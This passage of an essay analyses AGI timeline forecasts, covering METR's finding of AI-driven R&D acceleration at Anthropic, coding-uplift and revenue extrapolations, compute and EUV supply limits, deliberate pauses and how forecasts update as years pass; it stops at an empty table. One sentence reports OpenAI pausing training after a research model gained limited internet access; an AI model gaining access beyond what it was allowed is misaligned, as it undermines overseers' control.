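Recent evidence suggests that this feedback has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation at the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

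If time horizons also began doubling twice as fast in November 2026, every two months instead of every four, the 80% horizon would reach one work-year around March 2028 instead of mid-2029. But outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also warned that the test scores it used cover tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate the real gain. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

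### Why the model now uses coding speed and revenue

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was dissatisfied with relying on time horizons alone. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how much easier each doubling would become, and plausible answers gave very different dates. The group therefore added two more ways of estimating how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

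The group prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates the gain, which is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2, that the gain would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with the uplift in August 2026 if his other two estimates are unchanged.

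| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings of the gain needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The two lowest values come from a METR study, and METR thinks they are too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The highest is the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026. Across the whole range, the date changes by about two and a half years. The target matters less than it does for time horizons, where nobody is sure that a target exists.

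The five-month doubling time has weaker support. Anthropic's surveys had shown the uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies the gain doubled every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one of the models involved was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. Employees probably overrate how much AI helps them. The growth rate is still right if they always overrate the gain by the same proportion, but they may well have become more enthusiastic as the models improved, which would make the measured growth too fast. Infobae reports that METR reviewed informal staff votes at Anthropic in October, some of which put the speed-up as high as 12-fold, and considered them very weak evidence.

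The revenue method links the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is roughly a year's progress. The forecasters expected growth to slow, estimated the current rate at five- to sevenfold a year, and then guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder.

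Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident in his forecast. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods extend the same rapid improvement since 2024, and the same people chose the inputs. They conceded that they might have favoured values that fitted their existing views. Their colleague Brendan Halstead, by contrast, thought the probabilities from his version of the model were too high. He lowered the chance of the automated coder arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%, partly to allow for unknown obstacles and the chance that AI's reliability and honesty would lag behind its technical skill.

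### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd uses revenue more directly. He puts the annual revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion in autumn 2026 and notes that it has more than tripled each year for over four years. An AI industry earning $10 trillion a year would probably have systems close to AGI, in the sense of AI that can do most remote work. Reaching that revenue requires a 100-fold increase, which at threefold growth a year would take log(100)/log(3), or 4.2 years, until the end of 2030. Growth has been speeding up, from 3-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. At the latest rate, revenue would reach $10 trillion around the middle of 2029.

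Todd calls the $10 trillion target an order-of-magnitude guess. It is a little under a tenth of the world's GDP, while white-collar wages make up about a quarter. An error in the target would change the date moderately. If revenue tripled each year, it would reach $1 trillion in late 2028 and $25 trillion in late 2031.

This extrapolation comes close to assuming its conclusion. AI companies can earn $10 trillion only if AI can do a large part of the world's office work, so anyone who expects revenue to keep tripling until it reaches that level already expects something like AGI. Todd says that if AI stopped improving, customers would run out of profitable uses and growth would slow. Demand has kept up with the technology so far, but the past trend can't show whether sales will level off at $1 trillion, once AI has become an excellent tool for people who still run the projects.

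His overall estimate allows for this. If nobody pauses AI development, he assigns about 40% to AI transforming the world within the next few years, 30% to that happening later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He adds that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

### The case for later dates

The main argument for later dates is that AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, that most jobs consist largely of other work, and that AI will remain poor at that work for a long time. Forecasters who make this argument accept that AI will soon surpass people at mathematics and much of programming.

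The first premise has good support. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, presents new evidence from its tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of this evidence. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities kept improving exponentially. But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

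Todd replies that progress on messier work is also fast but started from a lower level. METR found similar rates of improvement on the messier tasks in its older set. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. Developers can also use AI to grade strategies or essays, since judging a good plan is usually easier than making one. The poor results on philosophical arguments are a reason for caution about AI grading, because an AI that judges badly will train its successor badly. However, a low score at one date doesn't show how fast scores are rising, and METR's open-ended tasks are too new to show a trend.

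The second premise is about what jobs contain. If coding takes up half of a software engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's output rises only 1.8-fold, because the other half takes as long as before. Deciding what to build, coordinating with colleagues and understanding a large, old codebase could keep limiting output for years. Forecasters with early dates answer that AI research has more checkable parts than most jobs, so AI could speed up the research that fixes its own weaknesses before it can do an ordinary office job. That answer depends on how much of research is checkable. Choosing a research direction is not, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

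Other sceptics point out that AI models learn little on the job. A new employee improves over months by remembering corrections and learning how the organisation works, while a model's training is largely finished before anyone uses it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI needs to learn continually, and from far fewer examples, before it can do most jobs, and that this may require a breakthrough. Larger models that can process more material at once might be a good enough substitute, and Todd thinks researchers will probably find at least one important new method by 2030, as they have every year or two recently. The objection need not imply a very late date. Patel's own median for AI that learns white-collar jobs as easily as a person does was 2032, according to *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought.

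Reliability is easier to quantify. If an AI gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, it completes 20 steps in a row only 12% of the time. At 99%, it completes them 82% of the time. A modest improvement in each step can therefore make a useless product useful, which is why Todd expects AI to take over some kinds of work rather suddenly.

Many jobs need better than 80% reliability, though. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take far more tasks, and very short ones. Its formula can give a rough estimate. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, β is about 0.84 and the 99% horizon is about four minutes. This estimate may be badly wrong, because the curve is fitted to ordinary successes and failures rather than such rare failures. But if it is roughly right and all the horizons grow together, the 99% horizon would reach 3.1 hours after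 about five and a half more doublings, or just under two years at four months each. In that case, requiring higher reliability would delay AGI but not put it decades away.

A forecaster whose median is several decades away must expect an obstacle that current trends will not overcome. Ege Erdil's *The case for multidecade AI timelines*, which 80,000 Hours describes as probably the most influential argument against near-term AGI, argues that remote work requires several abilities AI still lacks, such as staying on course through a long project. He thinks progress on these abilities depends on more computing power and on data from the real economy, and that a company could not make up for a shortage of either just by automating its researchers. Forethought gives his median for full automation of remote work as 2045.

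If Erdil is right, a work-year horizon in 2029 would be an impressive software result but little more, because further research would still have to wait for experiments, chips and workplace experience. METR's report on Anthropic is some evidence against this view, because the company's progress accelerated without faster growth in computing power, but METR measured that acceleration on the kind of well-defined tasks where Erdil would expect AI to do well. His forecast also requires several of the missing abilities to stay out of reach for a long time, even while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars trying to develop them. Todd thinks most of the obstacles on his own list of objections could eventually be overcome, but that they could delay AGI until the late 2030s.

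### What lasting disagreement implies

Todd, Kokotajlo and Erdil have seen much the same evidence and still disagree by a decade or more. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that this disagreement is itself a reason for uncertainty, and that most people should have a broad distribution rather than short or long timelines. Many intelligent and well-informed people disagree, and they bring different kinds of knowledge from different fields. Someone who puts nearly all the probability on a few years has to assume that the people who disagree are very unlikely to have seen something important. Yet when two equally good judges disagree, each has about an even chance of being closer to the truth.

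A simple way to act on this is to average several forecasters' distributions. Suppose three equally credible forecasters give AGI a 50%, 20% and 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of arriving after 2050 or never. Their average gives 25% by 2030 and 30% after 2050 or never. Anyone who adopts this average has to take both possibilities seriously, even though the first and third forecasters could each almost ignore one of them.

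Ord's other reason is that the forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord calculated that this forecast gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still.

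Ord's median forecast for "transformative AI" was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defined the term as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He gave it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. He wanted people to prepare for an early arrival while also starting projects that take years to produce results, such as books, organisations and new fields of research.

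The people who disagree may not be equally good judges. 80,000 Hours observes that those who know most about the technology seem to have the earliest dates, which could justify giving them more weight. But, like the AGI researchers in Armstrong and Sotala's data, some of them may have chosen their work because they already expected AGI soon. Some of the disagreement is also about definitions. Kokotajlo's 2030, Patel's 2032 and Erdil's 2045 are medians for three different achievements, so anyone who averaged them would partly mistake a difference in definitions for uncertainty about one event. Ord is aware of this problem and states each forecaster's definition, but a careful average would require converting the forecasts to a common definition first.

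A broad distribution can also be centred too late. Ord's range implies about a 10% chance of transformative AI before March 2029, while in November the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The two forecasts conflict even though TED-AI is a somewhat different milestone, because it would probably have large effects on research.

Others were also alarmed that month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. It also quotes Cotra, now at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. By Ord's own reasoning, changes of mind among well-informed people should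 move his median earlier, but they give him less reason to narrow his range because the disagreement remains. Mother Jones reports that even in this community most people expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, and Naam published his case against the short forecasts the same month.

thezvi, who expects AGI much sooner than Ord does, arrives at similar practical advice. He thinks that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it works only when the decisive events happen in 2027.

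## Why the yearly chance of AGI may fall after about 2030

In an article for 80,000 Hours, Todd argues that the yearly chance of AGI will peak around the end of this decade and then decline. He says AI has improved because companies keep using much more compute and hiring many more researchers, and neither can keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. By about 2028 to 2032, he argues, either AI will be good enough to sustain its own progress or progress will slow down. If he is right, even someone who doubts that AGI will arrive within five years has reason to think it more likely to arrive in 2029 than in 2036.

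### What slower growth does to the odds

Todd estimates that the compute available for training and running AI triples every year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 2.1 years. If growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, the next tenfold increase takes 5.7 years.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute has a 30% chance of being enough for AGI. While compute triples every year, a tenfold increase takes about 2.1 years, so the yearly chance is 1 − 0.7^(1/2.1), or about 16%. When growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 5.7 years, and the yearly chance drops to 1 − 0.7^(1/5.7), or about 6%. The 30% is invented, but the yearly chance falls by more than half unless the chance per tenfold increase is very high.

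Todd estimates that better algorithms make the same compute go three times further each year. Combined with threefold growth in compute, this makes effective compute grow ninefold a year, or 81-fold in two years. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving as before, an 81-fold gain would take 2.9 years. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so algorithmic progress could slow too. If it slowed as much as compute growth, the same gain would take 5.4 years. Todd similarly estimates that two years of progress at the earlier rate would take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also grew much more slowly.

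*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the slower end of that range. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. Its evidence is that time horizons rose steadily with training compute in two model families, Llama and Qwen, at about the same rate in both. This shows that compute matters, but it is weaker evidence that algorithms would improve more slowly with less compute.

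If the relationship holds and growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold, time horizons would double every 11 months instead of every 4. METR's horizons for software and for on-screen computer use are five to seven doublings apart, so closing that gap would take four and a half to six years instead of about two. A forecaster who thinks AGI will still be that many doublings away at the end of 2029 should expect it in the mid-2030s instead of around 2031.

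### Chips and the machines that print them

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phone chips, so it could make many more AI chips by making fewer phone chips. Todd estimates that AI chips already take up about half of that capacity, so their share can double only once more. After that, further growth will depend on new factories and on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and come only from the Dutch company ASML.

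Todd thinks that even at full capacity, ASML might make only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), which he rounds to 50%.

Todd bases this partly on a calculation that Dylan Patel, who runs a semiconductor research firm, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. Making enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to fill a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two million passes through an EUV machine. One machine can do nearly 600,000 passes a year, so making a gigawatt of chips a year takes about 3.5 machines. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines, and Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, an increase of roughly 20% a year, in line with Todd's figure.

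Those 700 machines could make enough AI chips each year to draw 200 gigawatts, if they made none for phones and personal computers. That is a high limit, since the figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 22 gigawatts, if OpenAI's data centres are typical.

ASML has since announced a faster expansion, with plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, which is close to Patel's 70 a year. If the planned increases apply to these machines, ASML will make about 118 in 2028, more than Patel expected for 2030. The total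 number of machines would then grow by 27% in 2028 and, without further expansion, by 21% in 2029. Todd's estimate for 2029 therefore still holds, although ASML is also making its machines faster. ASML expects to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and the first phase of its new site won't be ready until 2029.

### Electricity, money and people

Todd calculates that if AI chip sales stayed at their current level, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Ten times as many chips would need 40%, and building enough power plants to supply them would take years. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price. Patel also thinks power is an easier problem than chips, because chip factories take two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months.

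Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028. Todd thinks another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. But Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030 if companies invested hundreds of billions.

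Even companies with enough money have to wait for construction, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimates how long the wait is.

| What a larger AI project requires | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
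| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors will probably want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one, so scaling slows as that wait gets longer. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

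That five-year delay depends heavily on a rough guess about how much the wait grows as compute increases. OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, and each step of that size adds about a third of a year to the wait. Over five steps, the extra waits are 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 years, or about five years in total. But the article also gives a figure of eight months per tenfold increase in compute, with four months as a possible lower figure. At four months, the total delay would be less than two years. Some companies also build much faster than the table suggests. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

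Rapid growth in the number of researchers may last slightly longer. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. At that pace, it would employ nearly a million people by 2035. Todd expects the research workforce to grow quickly until the end of the decade and more slowly in the early 2030s, unless AI can do researchers' work by then.

### Is growth slowing already?

The evidence up to November 2026 shows at most a slight slowdown in the growth of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 entry in its *Publications* puts growth over the latest year at 2.6-fold. This is still faster than the 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027 that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in April 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that growth will slow further, mainly because of the shortage of EUV machines.

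The leading companies are growing faster than the industry. In November, Epoch AI reported that compute spending was rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so OpenAI's growth has sped up since the article on lead times was published. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

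The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world total only while other companies still have a large share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the total.

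For computing power to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even after allowing for cheaper chips. AI companies and their suppliers already spend close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, they would need to spend more than $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

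Training runs have also lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that companies will reach that length around 2027. If training compute is growing fourfold a year, the end of this lengthening alone would cut growth to 2.9-fold a year, unless companies use more chips to make up for it.

Several ways of growing faster than the chip industry therefore run out within a few years of one another. This makes a slowdown around 2030 likely, but it would probably be gradual, because even with flat spending, companies would add chips every year and the chips would keep improving.

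### Todd's three scenarios

Todd sketches three futures:

- **Fast:** AI transforms the world within the next few years, perhaps as early as next year.
- **Medium:** this hasn't happened by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but AI is close enough that the automated coder still arrives in the early 2030s. AGI might follow a year later, or after a slower transition of three to ten years.
- **Long:** AI becomes excellent at clearly defined tasks but can't do the long, ill-defined work that would transform the economy. The world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades.

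He gives these scenarios weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, in that order, though he admits the weights shift from day to day. The medium scenario has to happen before 2036, and the last 30% also covers every other outcome. He asks readers not to quote the exact figures in his chart of yearly probabilities.

The weights imply a milder decline than his argument suggests. If the fast scenario covers 2027 to 2029, a 40% chance over three years is about 16% a year. Half of the remaining 60% falls in the six years from 2030 to 2035, which gives about 11% a year. If the fast scenario ends a year earlier, the yearly chance drops from 23% to 9%. The yearly chance after 2035 depends on how he would divide the last 30%. If a third of it fell between 2036 and 2045, the yearly chance would be about 4%.

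### Could companies get past the limits?

High revenue could pay for more factories. Patel points out that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $50 billion but relies on only about $1.2 billion of EUV machines, so its owners could easily pay ASML more. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years. Customers also want more than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it grows 3.4-fold.

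Still, money can't remove these limits quickly. ASML depends on thousands of suppliers, and the specialists who make its mirrors can't train replacements in a few months. Companies would also probably earn the several trillion dollars a year needed to remove the limits only once AGI was already close, which is compatible with Todd's argument. But if AI earned a trillion or two dollars a year as a very good tool, companies could pay for years of further growth without having AGI. The yearly chance of AGI might then stay high well into the 2030s, which would count against his argument.

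AI could also replace the scarce researchers, as METR's report on Anthropic suggests it has begun to do. But automated researchers need chips to run on as well as for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the shortage of compute the best objection to the idea that AI could keep improving itself faster and faster without more hardware. An automated coder could therefore speed up research far more if it arrived in 2028, while compute is still growing quickly, than if it arrived in 2033.

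A new method might need much less compute. By Todd's count, fundamental advances such as deep learning come about once a decade. If one in four were enough to produce AGI, they would add about 2.5 percentage points to the yearly chance, however slowly compute grew. However, Todd thinks researchers keep finding new methods because they have more and more compute and colleagues, so these discoveries might become rarer if that growth slows. Better hardware design can also help. In the year when raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI.

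Past predictions of a limit also give reason for doubt. *AI and Compute*, a report from the Georgetown research centre CSET, online by May 2022, calculated that if the trend at the time continued, training a single model would soon take every GPU in every data centre for three years. It concluded that AI researchers would have to rely less on adding compute. Researchers could not have kept up that trend, but they still made great progress with slower growth in compute. In August 2024 the research firm Omdia forecast that growth in AI chip sales would slow sharply after 2026 and that sales would reach $151 billion in 2029 (EP&T Magazine, *AI data centre chip demand to reach $151B in 2029*, 2024). By March 2026, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimated, Nvidia alone was earning at a rate of about $160 billion a year.

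Earlier shortages, such as those of chip packaging and power, were easier to solve. Dylan Patel argues that these supply chains are simpler, and that chipmakers met much of the demand by moving capacity from phones and PCs to AI. Little of that capacity is left to move. The failure of past predictions that such limits would slow AI is therefore a good reason to doubt any exact date for a slowdown, but a weaker reason to expect that no slowdown will happen.

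Some calculated limits on compute are too high to matter. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) finds that a shortage of skilled workers makes it unlikely that the world's cumulative compute capacity will exceed 10^36 operations by 2034. But if the stock of compute at the end of 2025 tripled every year until then, it could perform only about 2 × 10^34 operations in total, a fiftieth of that limit.

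### If people slow AI down on purpose

Governments or companies could also delay AGI deliberately, even with enough chips and researchers. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

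Pauses of a month or less hardly affect a forecast. Time horizons are doubling every four months, so a month without progress sets them back by a quarter of a doubling, and rival companies keep working in the meantime. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but by 17 November Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

An international agreement could cause a much longer delay. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) introduces an interview with Kokotajlo about *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo presents the plan as a proposal, not a prediction, so 2040 is not a new forecast. It is also not a date for AGI, because only 8% of Americans in the scenario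 have paid work by the mid-2030s, so AI would already be doing most jobs.

A deliberate pause would also differ from a shortage of chips, because the yearly chance would fall while the pause lasted and could rise again afterwards, perhaps above its earlier level if factories had kept making chips throughout. A war over Taiwan could have a similar effect by cutting off the supply of new chips for several years. Todd cites a forecast from February 2025 that gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030.

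Some forecasts don't allow for a deliberate slowdown. Todd's weights and, since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no major pause. Respondents to the HLMI question must assume no major disruption to science, so many of them probably ignore the possibility of a long ban. Anyone who simply extends a trend in time horizons or revenue also assumes no major pause. The LEAP panel's date of 2050 assumes only that AGI arrives before 2100, so its members could account for possible pauses.

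Some of these forecasts leave out the chance of a pause, so a reader has to adjust them for it before comparing them with the others. Todd's weights give a 70% chance of transformative AI before 2036 if there is no major pause. Someone who accepts those weights but thinks there is a 20% chance of a pause lasting beyond 2035 would lower the forecast to 56%, which is 80% of 70%.

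## How an estimate should change when a date passes

A forecast needs adjusting whenever time passes without AGI. If the forecaster has learned nothing else, they remove the probability they had assigned to the years that have passed and scale up the rest until it adds to 100% again. In practice, forecasters do learn other things, mostly from milestones that AI has reached or missed, and these can move the forecast date much further than the passage of time alone.

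### Removing the years that have gone

Take again the invented forecast with a modal year of 2029 and a median early in 2033. It gave AGI a 6% chance of arriving in 2027. If that year ends without AGI, 94% is left, and the forecaster divides every later figure by 0.94. The chance for 2028 rises from 10% to 10.6%, and the chance of arrival after 2060 or never rises from 20% to 21.3%. In general, if F(t) is the original chance of arrival by date t, and date s has passed without AGI, the new chance of arrival by t is

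(F(t) − F(s))/(1 − F(s)).

If AGI has not arrived by date s, the new median is the date at which the original forecast F(t) reaches (1 + F(s))/2, halfway between F(s) and 100%. This is above 50% if the forecaster gave the elapsed years any chance, so the median moves later. Someone who announces a later median every January may only be adjusting the same original forecast for another year without AGI.

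The size of the move varies a lot. In the invented forecast, the median moves from early 2033 to the end of 2033 after one year without AGI, to the end of 2035 after two, and, if the 22% for 2036 to 2060 is spread evenly, to about 2042 after three. The remaining wait until the median date goes from a little over six years to 6, 7 and then nearly 13. The last jump is so large because the forecaster had put a lot of probability on 2029 and little on any single year after 2035.

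### Three forecasts with the same median

Whether the remaining wait grows or shrinks depends on the shape of the distribution. The table shows how many years remain until the median, as time passes, for three forecasts that all start with a median five years away.

| Forecast | At the start | After 2 years without AGI | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance of 13% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
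| Normal curve, standard deviation of 3 years | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Lognormal curve, log standard deviation of 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 12.1 |

If AGI has a constant 13% chance of arriving each year, it has about a 50% chance of arriving within five years. If five years pass without AGI, the chance for the next five is still about 50%, so the forecaster's median arrival date moves five years later.

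The normal curve is the familiar bell shape. After five years half of its probability has gone, so the new median is the point that originally had 75% of the probability below it. On a normal curve this lies 0.674 standard deviations above the old median, at 5 + 0.674 × 3, or 7.0 years, which leaves a wait of two. (The curve also puts about 5% of its probability before the starting date, but this doesn't affect the result.)

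In a lognormal forecast, the logarithm of the wait follows a normal curve, so the forecast may be off by some factor rather than by a fixed number of years. If the median wait is 5 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.5, the 75% point is 5 × e^(0.674 × 1.5), or 13.8 years. Once the 5 years have passed without AGI, that point is 8.8 years away.

A normal curve suits a project such as a bridge, where the builders can see how much work is left. A forecaster who uses one for AGI would, after ten years without success, expect AGI within a year, although it is already five years late. Most people in that position would conclude that they had misjudged the difficulty. The lognormal curve suits someone who can't tell whether AGI is two years away or fourteen, since the middle half of the forecast runs from 1.8 to 13.8 years.

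The yearly chance rises steadily under the normal curve, but under this lognormal it peaks at about 18% within the first year, then falls to 11% after five years and 7% after ten. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found a similar pattern in how long database facts last before newer ones replace them. A lognormal fitted those lifetimes better than the main alternative, and over most of the observed range, older facts were less likely to be replaced soon.

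### The Lindy effect

If the remaining wait for AGI grows the longer AGI fails to arrive, that is an example of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted long to last longer still. A book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. John D. Cook's *The Lindy effect* (2012) contrasts people, who have fewer years left as they age, with radioactive atoms, whose expected wait before decay never changes, and technologies, which tend to last longer the older they are. These cases correspond to the normal, constant and lognormal forecasts, respectively.

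*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect also appears when the true yearly chance is constant but unknown. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of AGI is equally likely to be 20% or 5%. The probability of five years without AGI is 33% in the first case and 77% in the second. After five such years, the forecaster should therefore give the 20% figure a weight of only 0.33/(0.33 + 0.77), or 30%. The estimated yearly chance drops from 12.5% to 9.5%, and the median remaining wait grows from 6 years to about 8.5. The estimate changes because the five years are evidence against the 20% figure, not because AI research has become harder. Davidson's rule lowers the yearly chance after each failed trial for the same reason.

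An average of several people's forecasts also behaves like this. Earlier, three equally credible forecasters gave AGI a 50%, 20% and 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and their average gave a 30% chance that it would arrive after 2050 or never. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, the forecasters' weights in the average should shift from a third each to 22%, 36% and 42%. The chance of arrival after 2050 or never then rises to 40%.

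According to Ord, the wait eventually stops growing if the forecaster is sure that the yearly chance is above some minimum. In the example with 20% and 5%, the median wait can never exceed 13.5 years, which is the median at a constant 5% a year. The effect disappears if the yearly chance itself rises exponentially, which Ord suggests may be why people don't show it in old age.

That last condition matters for AGI, because compute and the research workforce have grown exponentially. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, the yearly chance would rise exponentially too, and a long history of failure would not imply a long wait ahead. Davidson assumes instead that each 1% increase in effort has the same chance of success. Steady exponential growth then gives a constant yearly chance of unknown size, so the Lindy effect applies again. The effect is stronger if growth slows after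 about 2030, because the yearly chance would then fall as well.

By a crude version of Lindy reasoning, after 70 years of failure, AGI has an even chance of taking another 70 years or more. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule like this, which predicts how long something will last from its age alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that people usually know something about the relevant time scales and should use it. Gott's rule gave the journal Nature, about 123 years old in 1993, an even chance of lasting another 123 years and a 20% chance of lasting another 492. Including a typical time scale in the calculation lowers these chances to about 31% and 3%. For AGI, the relevant time scales include how long time horizons take to double and how long companies take to build chip factories. These are much shorter than 70 years, so the age of the field should have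 little influence on a forecast made in 2026.

### Todd's weights in January 2030

The scenarios in Todd's article for 80,000 Hours can be read as a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, a 30% chance from 2030 to 2035, and a 30% chance of later or never. This is a simplification because Todd gives no exact end date for his fast scenario and is writing about transformative AI rather than AGI. The table also assumes that the probability is spread evenly within each of the first two periods.

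| AGI has not arrived by the end of | Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 | Median date | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
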